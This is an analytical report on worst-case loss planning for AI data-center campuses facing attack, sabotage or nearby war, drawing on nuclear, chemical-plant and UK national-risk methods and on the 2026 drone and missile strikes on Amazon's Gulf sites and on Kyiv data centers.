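# Worst-case scenario planning for AI facilities under attack or sabotage

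## What an AI facility contains and what can be lost

Worst-case scenario planning means working out in advance how bad an event could credibly be, in order to decide what to protect, duplicate or insure, and which risks to accept. Operators of nuclear plants and insurers of factories have done this for decades, but it is recent for AI facilities. An AI facility is a data center, or a campus of several, that companies use to train AI models or run them for users. The events considered here are attack, sabotage and the spillover of war. To estimate the maximum damage, a planner needs an inventory of what is on the site and some idea of how the parts depend on one another.

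### What stands on the site

An AI facility's main equipment is its accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs); Google and Amazon also design their own. The chips sit in servers mounted in racks. Short links join the chips within a rack and a wider network joins the racks, so that thousands of chips can work as one machine. Storage systems hold the training data and the models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups these systems into four zones: computing, data storage, an access zone through which users' requests and outside data enter, and a management zone from which administrators configure and monitor the rest. The draft leaves the perimeter, the buildings, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff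 to separate work. A worst-case plan has to cover these as well as the four zones, because a facility with undamaged chips still stops if its cooling fails.

*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the chain of equipment that brings electricity to the chips. Conventional data centers typically draw less than 30 megawatts (MW) and mostly connect to the local distribution network, while an AI site that needs more than 100 MW connects to the high-voltage transmission grid. Transformers lower the voltage. An uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries with converters on either side, supplies power when the grid fails, and distribution units feed the racks, each of which can draw over 100 kilowatts. In a conventional data center, the batteries need to last only seconds, until on-site generators take over for some hours; AI sites may need batteries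 that last longer. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, which the cooling plant must remove continuously. The people on site include technicians, guards, administrators and, on a campus that is still growing, builders working next to halls already in use.

At a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, the AI company Anthropic uses chips owned by Amazon. *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a page by the research organization Epoch AI updated in October 2026, puts the campus at 1,037 MW of IT power in 18 working buildings, with a capital cost of $39.3 billion. IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone, without cooling. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A later count by Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest such site, with 1,246 MW.

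Most of that money is in the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. At New Carlisle, that would make about $27 billion of computing equipment. All these figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for this campus means about 740 to 1,450 MW. Any error in the power estimate also affects the cost estimate. The cost estimate is for funding a new site, which may differ a good deal from the value of the equipment on the day of a fire.

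### Training and deployment fail differently

Making a model, called training, is one computation spread over many chips, which repeatedly pool their results before any of them can continue. Deployment means running the finished model for users, handling many separate requests.

Because of the pooling, a single broken part normally stops a whole training job. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume. A failure wipes out everything computed since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces that loss, but *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on network faults in AI clusters, notes that it also puts more load on storage and the network.

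Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give figures from Meta that put the failure rate with 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves as little as 8, or 44% of the time, for training. Their remedy is to split the job into replicas of several thousand GPUs, each working on its own share of the data. A failure then takes one replica offline while the others continue, and the share of time spent training rises to 80%. The fragility of training therefore comes from the usual design, and engineers can reduce it. A cluster of this size spans several buildings, and Meta keeps each replica inside one building, so in principle losing a building would stop only the replicas inside it. However, the faults in Meta's records are things like bad memory and software bugs, which are much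 less severe than a fire in a data hall.

Checkpoints limit how much computation an attack can destroy, but not how long a company must wait for another cluster on which to resume training. If the company saves a checkpoint every hour and keeps the copies somewhere safe, it loses at most about an hour of computation.

Deployment tolerates failures better. A company serves a model from many replicas, each on anything from a few GPUs to several dozen, and when one replica fails the traffic moves to the others. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) argues from NVIDIA's experience that failures mainly reduce ready capacity and destroy little work in progress, since another replica can usually redo the interrupted part of a request within seconds. The paper reports 5,762 restarts over 18 weeks in a cluster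 of 918 GPUs, about 46 a day, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes. Recovery used 2,967 GPU-hours, roughly 0.1% of the cluster's capacity. That is far below Meta's 44%, but the cluster is about a hundredth of the size, and in most of the failures the GPU itself survived. The figure also leaves out the spare capacity that operators pay for to cover failures. If that capacity runs out while demand stays high, the remaining replicas cannot take all the displaced traffic and the service drops requests.

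For this reason operators spread replicas over places that should not fail together. *RTP-LLM* (2026), which describes a serving system at Alibaba, places them in multiple clusters and sites. Cloud companies offer customers availability zones for the same purpose. Each zone is one or more data centers within a cloud region, with power and networking independent of the region's other zones. *Availability Zones*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes zones up to about 100 km apart, close enough to keep copies of data in sync. Amazon designs them so that a power failure, water disruption, severed fiber, earthquake, fire, tornado or flood should not affect two at once, but it does not list attack. Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* says only that separation makes local outages or weather less likely to affect more than one zone, and advises customers with critical work to consider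 using several regions as well. A planner who assumes that two zones would fail independently under deliberate attack is therefore assuming more than either company promises.

### Attack, covert sabotage and nearby fighting

An open attack is a deliberate attempt to damage or disable a site without trying to hide the effect. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) distinguish direct physical action against data centers from indirect means such as cyber operations and economic coercion. In an open attack of either kind, the operator soon knows that something has gone wrong and can start to limit the loss.

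Covert sabotage is damage meant to go unnoticed or to pass for an ordinary fault. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counts tampering with hardware before installation among the neglected threats. Ordinary faults give some idea of how hard sabotage could be to detect. In a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silently corrupted data to just seven machines. The investigations took from several hours to several days, even though nobody was trying to hide the faults. While sabotage goes undetected, the harm accumulates, and any checkpoint the operator saves may contain it.

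Nearby fighting can shut down an AI facility even if no one targets it. Debris, a severed power line, closed roads or a staff evacuation can be enough. This risk depends more on the facility's location than on its value to an enemy. A deliberate attacker can choose when to strike and can hit several places at once, which rarely happens in an accident.

### Six kinds of loss

A single event can harm people, property, service, models and data, the public grid, and outside users who depend on the site. These losses fall on different parties, and one can be severe while another is minor.

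An attack or sabotage can kill or injure staff, builders and firefighters. These casualties also slow recovery. Clancy and Naugle include a skilled workforce among the resources an adversary may try to degrade, and a country can rebuild one only slowly and at high cost.

Property covers the buildings, the power and cooling plant and the computing equipment. *When data centres become targets*, Jabbour's 2026 opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, quotes an industry benchmark of $9.3 million to $15 million per megawatt for building a data center in the United States, with an average of about $11.7 million. The average is almost exactly what Epoch AI assumes for construction alone. Multiplying a site's megawatts by such a benchmark therefore probably leaves out the servers, which are worth about twice as much as the rest of the facility.

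Service is the computing that the site would have delivered, so its loss depends on how much capacity is missing and for how long. Jabbour also cites survey data in which most operators said their latest significant outage cost more than $100,000, and about one in five incidents cost more than $1 million. These sums are small compared with the value of a campus worth tens of billions of dollars, and they reflect ordinary outages, so they are of very little use in planning for the worst case.

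An attacker can destroy a company's only copy of a model or dataset, steal a copy while leaving the original in place, or alter the copy the company keeps. Guo and Tomlinson name model theft and the poisoning of training data among the major threats. IAPS puts the investment behind the weights of a leading model (the numbers that make up the trained model) at hundreds of millions of dollars, and warns that a thief can easily use them. Backups protect against destruction but not theft, and they help against corruption only if they were made before the tampering.

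A facility can disrupt the public grid by protecting itself, even if none of its servers are destroyed. Data centers switch to backup power at even minor disturbances. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a transmission fault in Virginia after which several data centers switched at once. The grid lost 1,500 MW of demand, its frequency and voltage swung, and its operators had to intervene. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) note in *From Grid to Chip* that the return of disconnected load can cause swings too.

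Outside users own no part of the site but rely on it for things like payments, logistics, health care and government services. After Iranian drones struck Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, Jabbour writes, an Emirati insurance platform needed a regulator's approval to move its work abroad because local rules require insurance data to stay in the country. Its outage therefore depended on the law as well as the damage. Adding users' losses to the operator's can count refunds and lost fees twice.

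### Bounds and credible worst cases

A bound is an upper limit on a loss, together with the assumptions under which it holds. Suppose a campus has ten buildings, spaced well apart. Each building and its contents are worth $2 billion, close to the average at New Carlisle, and fire walls divide each building into four equal halls. The most property a fire can destroy depends on what the planner assumes about the walls and about the person who starts the fire.

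| Extent of the fire | Assumption about fire walls | Assumption about the attacker | Bound on property loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hall | They hold | Starts one fire | $0.5 billion |
| One building | They fail, but the gap to the next building stops the fire | Starts one fire | $2 billion |
| Whole campus | They fail in every building | Starts fires in all ten buildings | $20 billion |

The credible worst case is the most severe outcome that a stated rule requires the planner to prepare for. If the rule is to assume one fire that the building's interior walls do not contain, the credible worst case is a $2 billion loss. If the rule is to assume intruders who can set fire to three buildings at once, the loss is $6 billion. The second rule also requires a written description of the intruders, which security planners call a design basis threat. Neither rule requires the planner to prepare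 for the loss of the whole campus, although that remains imaginable.

A bound also covers only one kind of loss. If a single training job of the usual design runs across all ten buildings, a fire in one hall destroys a fortieth of the property but stops all of the training, at least until engineers restart the job on the remaining machines.

Which bound matters depends on who is using it. An operator choosing between better fire walls, wider spacing and a second site wants to know how much each would lower the figure. An insurer has to decide how much it can afford to cover at one address. Regulators decide which companies must prepare. As Jabbour notes, the United Kingdom announced in 2024 that it would designate data centers as critical national infrastructure, and the European Union's NIS2 rules place security duties on cloud and data center providers. IAPS wants a security standard that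 governments could write into procurement and export rules, and that companies could use to show insurers and customers how well they protect a site. A defense ministry must divide a limited number of guards and air defenses among many sites, and the price of the buildings may matter less to it than whether the country could do without the computing inside them.

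## Choosing a rule for what counts as a credible worst case

The usefulness of a credible worst case depends on the rule that defines it. Planners for AI facilities can borrow from older fields, where regulators have argued for decades over how severe an event they should ask people to prepare for. The rules for nuclear plants, chemical plants and national emergencies set quite different thresholds.

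### Nuclear power: from credible accidents to probabilities

Early reactor regulators planned around the maximum credible accident, the worst accident experts considered believable. A related term, design-basis accident, means one that the plant must be able to withstand without a dangerous release of radioactivity. Anything more severe is a beyond-design-basis event. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, explains that regulators combined this approach with cautious engineering assumptions and several layers of protection. Until the mid-1960s, they assumed that the last layer, the containment building around the reactor, would hold in every case, so they concluded that even the maximum credible accident would harm nobody outside.

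In the 1950s a congressional committee working on a law about compensation for nuclear accidents asked for an estimate of their consequences. Brookhaven National Laboratory provided one in the Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 report *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. The study assumed that a 500 MW (thermal) reactor suddenly lost its coolant and that the emergency cooling and the containment both failed. It estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

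The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* calls the accident studied in WASH-740 a maximum credible accident, but the label fits badly because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not think reactors needed to withstand it. After polling experts, the AEC put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. WASH-740 therefore estimated a very large loss but gave no rule for deciding whether to prepare for it. A planner who only adds up the value of everything on an AI campus also has a loss estimate without such a rule.

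A 1965 update estimated 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, even worse than the earlier results, mainly because reactors had grown. The AEC then looked for a estimate of how likely such an accident was. One contractor, with very little operating data, concluded that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

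In 1966, experts reviewing two large new reactors lost confidence in containment because they realized that a melted core might breach it. General Electric proposed making the emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible, and an AEC task force endorsed the idea. An industry association argued against research into extreme accidents because a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur". Nobody had shown that the consequences of a meltdown were smaller than Brookhaven had estimated. Engineers had stopped treating a meltdown as credible because they trusted the emergency cooling, and any rule that lets operators count their own protections tempts them to do the same.

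The first beyond-design-basis event to receive much attention was a failure of the shutdown system during an ordinary disturbance. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that shutdown systems fail about once in every thousand demands. Since a typical plant had such a disturbance every year, this meant about one failed shutdown a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, which the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer dismissed as "fake probabilities". Epler had allowed for common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts, as a shared manufacturing defect had already done to the shutdown relays of a West German reactor. A calculation that treats the parts as independent can easily produce a figure as low as General Electric's.

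In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to try again with better tools. His team of nearly 60 experts drew fault trees, diagrams that show how failures of individual parts can combine to make a whole system fail. Given a failure rate for each part, an analyst can calculate the probability that the system fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, describes the resulting report, WASH-1400 (1975), as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. WASH-1400 gave a likelihood for each size of loss instead of dividing accidents into credible and incredible ones. It calculated that events such as fires, dam failures and air crashes were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people.

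The worst accident in WASH-1400 would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, according to *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*, a summary by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group. WASH-740 gave almost the same death toll, so the main difference was the probability attached to it. Many critics did not trust that probability. Their complaints, according to Wellock, included incomplete data, flawed calculations and unsound comparisons with other risks, and the NRC partly rejected the report in 1979. However, WASH-1400 had correctly identified weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident that year. It was better at finding weak points in a plant than at proving that a disaster was too rare to plan for.

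### Chemical plants: fixed assumptions

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) avoids the argument over probabilities by fixing most of the assumptions in advance. Under the EPA's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2019), a company that holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance must work out how far a worst-case release would reach. For a toxic gas stored under pressure, the calculation goes as follows:

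1. Take the largest quantity that any single vessel or pipe holds, counting written procedures that limit how full it can be.
2. Assume that all of it escapes as gas at ground level within 10 minutes. A tank holding 30 tonnes would release 3 tonnes a minute.
3. Assume a wind of only 1.5 meters per second and very stable air, which disperse the gas slowly, together with the highest temperature of the past three years.
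4. Calculate how far the gas travels before its concentration falls to a listed limit, and estimate how many people live within that distance in any direction.

The company can count passive safeguards, such as dikes and blast walls, if they would survive the event that caused the release, but not active safeguards, which need people, machinery or power to work. If a smaller quantity under higher pressure or nearer the fence would reach farther than the contents of the biggest tank, the company must use the smaller quantity as its worst case.

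The company must also analyze a milder alternative to the worst case, such as a split hose or a leaking valve. This scenario must be more likely than the worst case, but its effects should still reach beyond the site boundary unless no such scenario would. The company can assume typical weather and include active safeguards that would still work. Local emergency planners then have both an outer limit and an accident they might realistically have to handle.

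The rule covers only accidental releases, and its definition of the public excludes the plant's own employees and contractors. The standard calculation assumes that only one vessel empties, even if another stands beside it. The result is a distance, which doesn't directly measure the cost of the damage or how long the plant would be closed. A process can qualify for lighter requirements if its worst-case distance reaches no homes or other public places, it has a clean five-year accident record, and the company has coordinated its emergency procedures with local responders. This gives companies a reason to keep smaller quantities in each vessel, much as an AI operator might divide a large data hall to lower its bound.

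### Civil emergencies: the worst plausible version

The British government plans for national emergencies with reasonable worst-case scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines one as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The *Health Security Risk Assessment* (UK government, 2025) states that such a scenario is not a forecast of what is most likely to happen. The department responsible for each risk should write a scenario that is "challenging yet plausible" and based on appropriate background information, according to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

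Officials draft a scenario, and experts from industry, academia, charities and local organizations challenge it. No formula determines whether it is plausible. The government then estimates how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do to things like human welfare, essential services and the economy. It considers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but only the next two for malicious acts, because these threats can change much faster.

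According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the 2026 register includes a new scenario of a sophisticated cyberattack on one or more colocation data centers, where customers rent space for their own equipment. In this scenario, disaster recovery takes days to weeks, and restoring the lost information could take years. The government gives the scenario a likelihood of 5–25% and expects it to cause up to 200 deaths and cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

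Even a 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, 25,000 times the AEC's one in a million. The comparison is rough, since one figure covers a whole country and the other a single reactor, but "worst case" clearly means something far more likely here than it did in WASH-740. The British method also has no fixed probability below which scenarios are excluded, so deciding which ones are too extreme is a matter of judgment. The scale has a band for likelihoods below 0.2%, and the register keeps a national power outage as an unlikely catastrophe.

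That judgment can go wrong when there is little history to draw on. The inquiry's guidance treats a lack of evidence as an obstacle to assessing a risk at all, and evidence on attacks against AI campuses is still thin. Writing several scenarios for the same risk can help. *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the British method, recommends scenario-building to explore uncertainty. Combinations of events are also difficult to handle, because each scenario describes one risk. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis said the government encourages policy makers to identify linked and compound risks at every update.

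### Three rules on one campus

Suppose an AI campus has four of the $2 billion buildings from the earlier example, each with four equal halls. The buildings are too far apart for fire to spread between them. The fire walls can resist a fire for two hours, all the halls have sprinklers, and the fire brigade normally arrives within half an hour.

A planner who borrows the nuclear design-basis approach might assume one fire and the failure of any one safeguard. This follows the single-failure criterion, under which a safety system must still work after one of its parts fails. The walls contain the fire until the brigade arrives if the sprinklers fail, and the sprinklers control it if a wall fails. Either way, the campus loses at most one hall, or $0.5 billion.

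Under the EPA's approach, the planner cannot count on sprinklers or firefighters, because both are active safeguards. The walls are passive, but they last only two hours and nothing puts the fire out before then, so the fire destroys the whole building. The gap around the building is also passive and keeps the fire from spreading, so the bound is $2 billion.

The British approach depends on what experts find plausible. Pool Re's *Terrorism Threat to Data Centres* (2026), from the UK's terrorism reinsurer, considers it highly likely that any terrorist attack on a British data center would involve an individual or a small group using simple means, such as fire or a vehicle. A panel might conclude that a small group could set fire to two buildings and that the fire brigade would save neither, which would mean a loss of $4 billion. The register also includes conventional attacks on infrastructure,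 so a panel considering war might choose the loss of all four buildings.

| Borrowed rule | Safeguards that count | Simultaneous failures | Intent | Bound on property loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear design basis | All except one | One fire and one failed safeguard | None | $0.5 billion |
| EPA worst case | Passive ones that survive the fire | One fire, all active safeguards fail | None | $2 billion |
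| UK reasonable worst case, small group | Whatever the panel thinks would work | Two fires | Deliberate | $4 billion |
| UK reasonable worst case, war | Whatever the panel thinks would work | Four buildings hit | Deliberate | $8 billion |

The probabilistic approach of WASH-1400 gives a single bound only after someone chooses a cutoff. Suppose a serious fire starts on the campus once in 100 years, the sprinklers fail one time in 50, and the brigade arrives too late one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the campus loses a whole building once in 500,000 years (100 × 50 × 100). A planner who prepares for anything more likely than one in a million per year has to include that loss, and the bound is $2 billion. With a cutoff of one in 100,000, the planner can ignore it, and the bound falls to $0.5 billion. The AEC's staff used an informal goal of one in a million for a major reactor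 accident, but as Wellock points out, nobody could verify such a figure without generations of operating experience, and AI campuses have existed for only a few years.

Even without an attacker, a worst case limited to one building may be too small. Swiss Re warns in *Insuring AI* (2026) that a tornado can damage several separate buildings on a campus at once. The loss could then exceed an insurer's probable maximum loss, an estimate that for man-made events typically assumes damage to one building or part of one. All the figures in the table cover only property, so they leave out the theft of a model.

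### Attackers who choose the time and place

One objection to borrowing these rules is that regulators wrote most of them for accidents, while an attacker can pick the time and targets and prepare for the safeguards.

The possibility of sabotage undermines the probabilistic approach most. The figure of one in 500,000 years came from multiplying three probabilities, which is valid only if the sprinklers and the fire brigade fail independently. An attacker who plans to defeat both removes that independence. The probability of losing the building is then roughly the probability that such an attacker tries and succeeds, which cannot be estimated from records of ordinary fires. The single-failure criterion and the N-1 rule, under which grid operators prepare to lose any one major component, have a similar problem because an attacker can cause more than one failure.

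The EPA wrote its rule for accidents, but it also works fairly well for attacks. An attacker who waits for a still night can't cause more harm than the rule predicts, because the calculation already assumes still air. Similarly, disabling the sprinklers on the invented campus would not raise the $2 billion bound, because the planner didn't rely on them when calculating it. However, the rule considers only one vessel, or in this case one building, and an attacker may choose several.

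The British method includes malicious acts from the start, so the objection applies only to what the panel can imagine. Experts who rely on past terrorism may choose a scenario in which a small group uses simple means. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's study of sites that train the most advanced models, expects capable state attackers and sophisticated insiders. This is compatible with Pool Re's assessment, which is about terrorists and ordinary British data centers, but a panel that read only one of the two would choose a very different scenario from a panel that read only the other.

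Fixed rules are easy to audit. An inspector can check the size of the largest tank, the strength of a wall and the arithmetic. The EPA requires companies to record their assumptions and the reasons for their choice of scenario. They must review the analysis at least every five years, and revise it within six months if a change on site could double or halve the distance. Competent engineers applying the same rule should get similar answers, which may not be true of expert panels. A fixed rule also stops a company from declaring an inconvenient event not credible, as General Electric tried to do with failed shutdowns.

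This is a good reason to have a fixed rule, but it doesn't show that the resulting number is high enough. An inspector can confirm that a planner correctly calculated the loss of one building without knowing whether one building was the right assumption. It is probably better to keep the fixed assumptions about safeguards and add a stated number of simultaneous attacks, taken from the site's design basis threat. For the invented campus, the planner could ignore all active safeguards and assume fires in two buildings. The bound would be $4 billion, the same as the first British panel's, but anyone could see how the planner reached it. The choice of two buildings is still a judgment, but it is written down in one place, where an insurer or regulator can dispute it.

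### How much of the analysis to publish

The AEC had trouble both when it published its worst case and when it didn't. Opponents of nuclear power quoted WASH-740 for years, and Time magazine thought the report's figures had probably caused more disaffection with nuclear plants than any critic's argument. The AEC then withheld the 1965 update, but people knew it existed. Antinuclear groups asked for it, as did Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska. The AEC refused them all but promised a new study, and that promise eventually led to WASH-1400.

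The AEC had worried mostly about public opinion. An AI facility has a better reason for secrecy, because a detailed worst case could show an attacker which combination of failures would do the most harm. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is a reduced, public version of an internal assessment and leaves out some highly sensitive subjects. In the foreword to an earlier edition, the minister Oliver Dowden wrote that the government had withheld information only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. The EPA's rule gives some outsiders more access than others. A company that uses its own proprietary software to model a release must let the responsible agency examine it, and must describe it to local emergency planners if they ask.

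An AI operator could do something similar by publishing the rule and the total, and showing the rest only to regulators, insurers and emergency services. An attacker would learn little of use from "Two buildings, no active safeguards, $4 billion" but much more from a list of the systems the two buildings share, so the operator should keep that list confidential. The public would then have to rely on somebody independent to check the confidential part.

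### No public rule for AI facilities yet

No public rule appears to set how severe an attack the operator of an AI facility should prepare for. The British scenario for colocation data centers comes closest, but it describes a risk to the whole country and would not limit the severity of attack that an individual AI campus has to plan for.

The Foundation for American Innovation examined how well widely used security standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and the catalog of controls in NIST's SP 800-53, suit a single-owner site that trains frontier models. It found that the standards were designed for other environments. Many of their controls still apply, but the standards do not treat model weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets. They also lack common terms for events such as tampering with a checkpoint or sabotaging a training run, and a worst-case planning rule cannot set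 the severity of an event it does not name. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to existing standards. It also advises operators to plan for long recoveries and for intruders who stay undetected for a long time, but does not specify how long in either case.

The draft by Guo and Tomlinson for NIST does not cover the physical site. It was open for public comment until September 25, 2026, and the law firm Wiley Rein summarizes it in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The threats it covers include insiders, silent data corruption and attacks on the links between data centers that train a model together. As the firm describes them, the recommendations concern protections such as strict access control and human approval for critical operations, but do not specify how many of these protections a planner should assume will fail. The guidance is voluntary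 for private companies, but the firm notes that earlier NIST security publications have become requirements for government contractors, so the final version could matter a good deal.

For now, operators have to write their own rules, so two companies with identical copies of the invented campus could honestly report worst cases of $0.5 billion and $4 billion. An insurer would have to read the assumptions behind each figure to learn that the campuses were identical.

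## Using the 2026 strikes on data centers as reference cases

Without a common rule, operators can at least check their assumptions against reference cases, meaning attacks that have already happened. Two wars produced several in 2026. Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March, Russia struck data centers in Kyiv in September, and Ukraine struck sites owned by the technology company Yandex and the bank Sberbank in October. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, told Scientific American that 2026 would be the first year in which drone strikes that destroy data centers became commonplace, and that he didn't think anyone had foreseen the risk (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

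A reference case can show that a worst-case estimate is too low. If drones have already halted two of a company's data centers within four days, an operator in a similar position should plan for losing at least two. The case can't show that even this estimate is high enough, because the next attack could be worse than any so far.

### Amazon in the UAE and Bahrain

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, and Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On the afternoon of March 1, an Amazon data center in the UAE was hit. Amazon at first mentioned only "objects" that had caused sparks and fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Amazon later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third facility, in Bahrain.

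The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and in some places water used to fight the fires did further damage. At the first site, the fire department cut the power, including the generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to restore it. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) cites internal reports that one site lost 14 racks of servers, with more racks affected, and that cooling systems failed. If the count is roughly right, the loss of servers probably caused much less of the outage than the damage to the building, power and cooling did.

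On March 3, two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region were significantly impaired, according to the company's notices in Pingoru's *Multiple services — me-south-1* (2026), an outage tracker's log. The third zone worked normally, except for some services that depended on the other two. In Bahrain, one zone had lost power. About 60 Amazon services were down in the region, and the outages affected some banks.

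In *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press report from March 3, Chan (2026) described the disruption as localized and limited compared with earlier software failures that spread worldwide. That assessment was reasonable at the time, but in April a disruption in a second Bahrain zone took the whole region offline.

Amazon's public estimates of the recovery time grew with almost every update:

| Date | What Amazon told customers |
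|---|---|
| March 1 | Restoring connectivity to the first UAE zone would take several hours |
| March 2 | Recovery would take at least a day |
| March 3 | Recovery would be prolonged, and customers should consider moving to other regions |
| April 30 | Disruption in both regions would last several more months |
| September 15 | Some data was beyond recovery, and there was no date for restoring service |

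Amazon's Bahrain region and parts of its UAE region were still out of service on October 26, nearly eight months after the first strike, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Amazon was replacing the damaged UAE infrastructure and promised an update in the coming months. It planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, at least ten months after the first damage there.

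The early estimates came before engineers could inspect the sites properly, so a planner should not take the length of an outage from an operator's first statement. Automatic outage records can also be misleading. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, after 50 days, but nine days later Amazon said that neither region could support customers' applications. Amazon had switched to private updates for affected customers on March 3, so the entry probably records the end of a public notice rather than a recovery.

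Amazon announced the permanent losses in two notices on September 15, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It could not restore anything that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region. In the UAE, the permanent loss covered one zone, mec1-az2. According to a copy of the UAE notice in StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, work continued on the other two "affected" zones. One of these, mec1-az1, was working normally on March 3, so the trouble had reached all three zones at some point, but Amazon gives no reason in the notice.

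Connor Martin gives a different account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, writing that Amazon could not restore data hosted exclusively at two of the three facilities damaged in March. Martin may have counted the UAE zone and the Bahrain region as one facility each, but Amazon counts zones and regions in its notices, not facilities. Martin's wording could also lead a reader to think that both of the UAE sites struck directly had permanently lost their data, which Amazon has not said. A planner should therefore record the loss as one of three zones in the UAE and the whole region in Bahrain.

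Most customers avoided the permanent loss because they had moved in time or had backups elsewhere. Dubai-based Careem moved its services to other Amazon regions overnight. In Bahrain, Amazon began advising customers to leave after the first zone failed in March, and most had done so before the second failed in April, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Those weeks of warning probably saved a great deal of data. Even the loss of a whole region could have been worse, because customers would have had no time to copy anything if an attacker had disabled both zones on the same day.

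The cost is harder to establish. Amazon waived its March charges in the two regions, worth about $150 million according to Tech Newsday, and had still not resumed billing at the end of April. If Amazon waived the same amount every month from March through October, the total would be about $1.2 billion. That would overstate its lost revenue, since customers who moved to other Amazon regions presumably pay for what they use there.

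Amazon's notices do not give the amount of data lost or the number of customers who lost it. The condition of the Bahrain buildings is also unclear. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles struck the Bahrain data center months after the drone strikes, and that Iranian state media claimed it had been "destroyed". Because that claim comes from the attacker, it should not count as confirmation.

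### Kyiv

On September 23, a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a Ukrainian web hosting company. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told Stokel-Walker that he arrived to find a column of black smoke and police around the block. The staff had been sheltering elsewhere. Other companies also lost equipment that day, including the web host Cityhost and the server company ITLDC.

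About one in 20 of MiroHost's customers lost service, according to Scientific American. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Росія знищила ще один датацентр у Києві* reports Olshansky's explanation that about 95% of customers were already operating outside Ukraine, where MiroHost had reserved capacity in three countries. The one-in-20 figure therefore reflects how few customers depended on the building, and planners can't use it to estimate what share of the customers inside a destroyed building would be back online soon. Delo.ua's *Россия уничтожила украинский дата-центр с мощностями MiroHost* gives 90% for the same statement, which would mean one customer in ten, but Scientific American's figure fits 95%.

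The attacks also caused internet problems for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. By the next morning, telecom companies reported that repairs were nearly complete, but some effects lasted longer. Cityhost had to bring up its backups on servers abroad and gave no completion date, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian web host Cityhost reports outages after Kyiv data center attack* (2026). Mediasat, itself a Cityhost customer, lost its newsroom email, though its website kept running.

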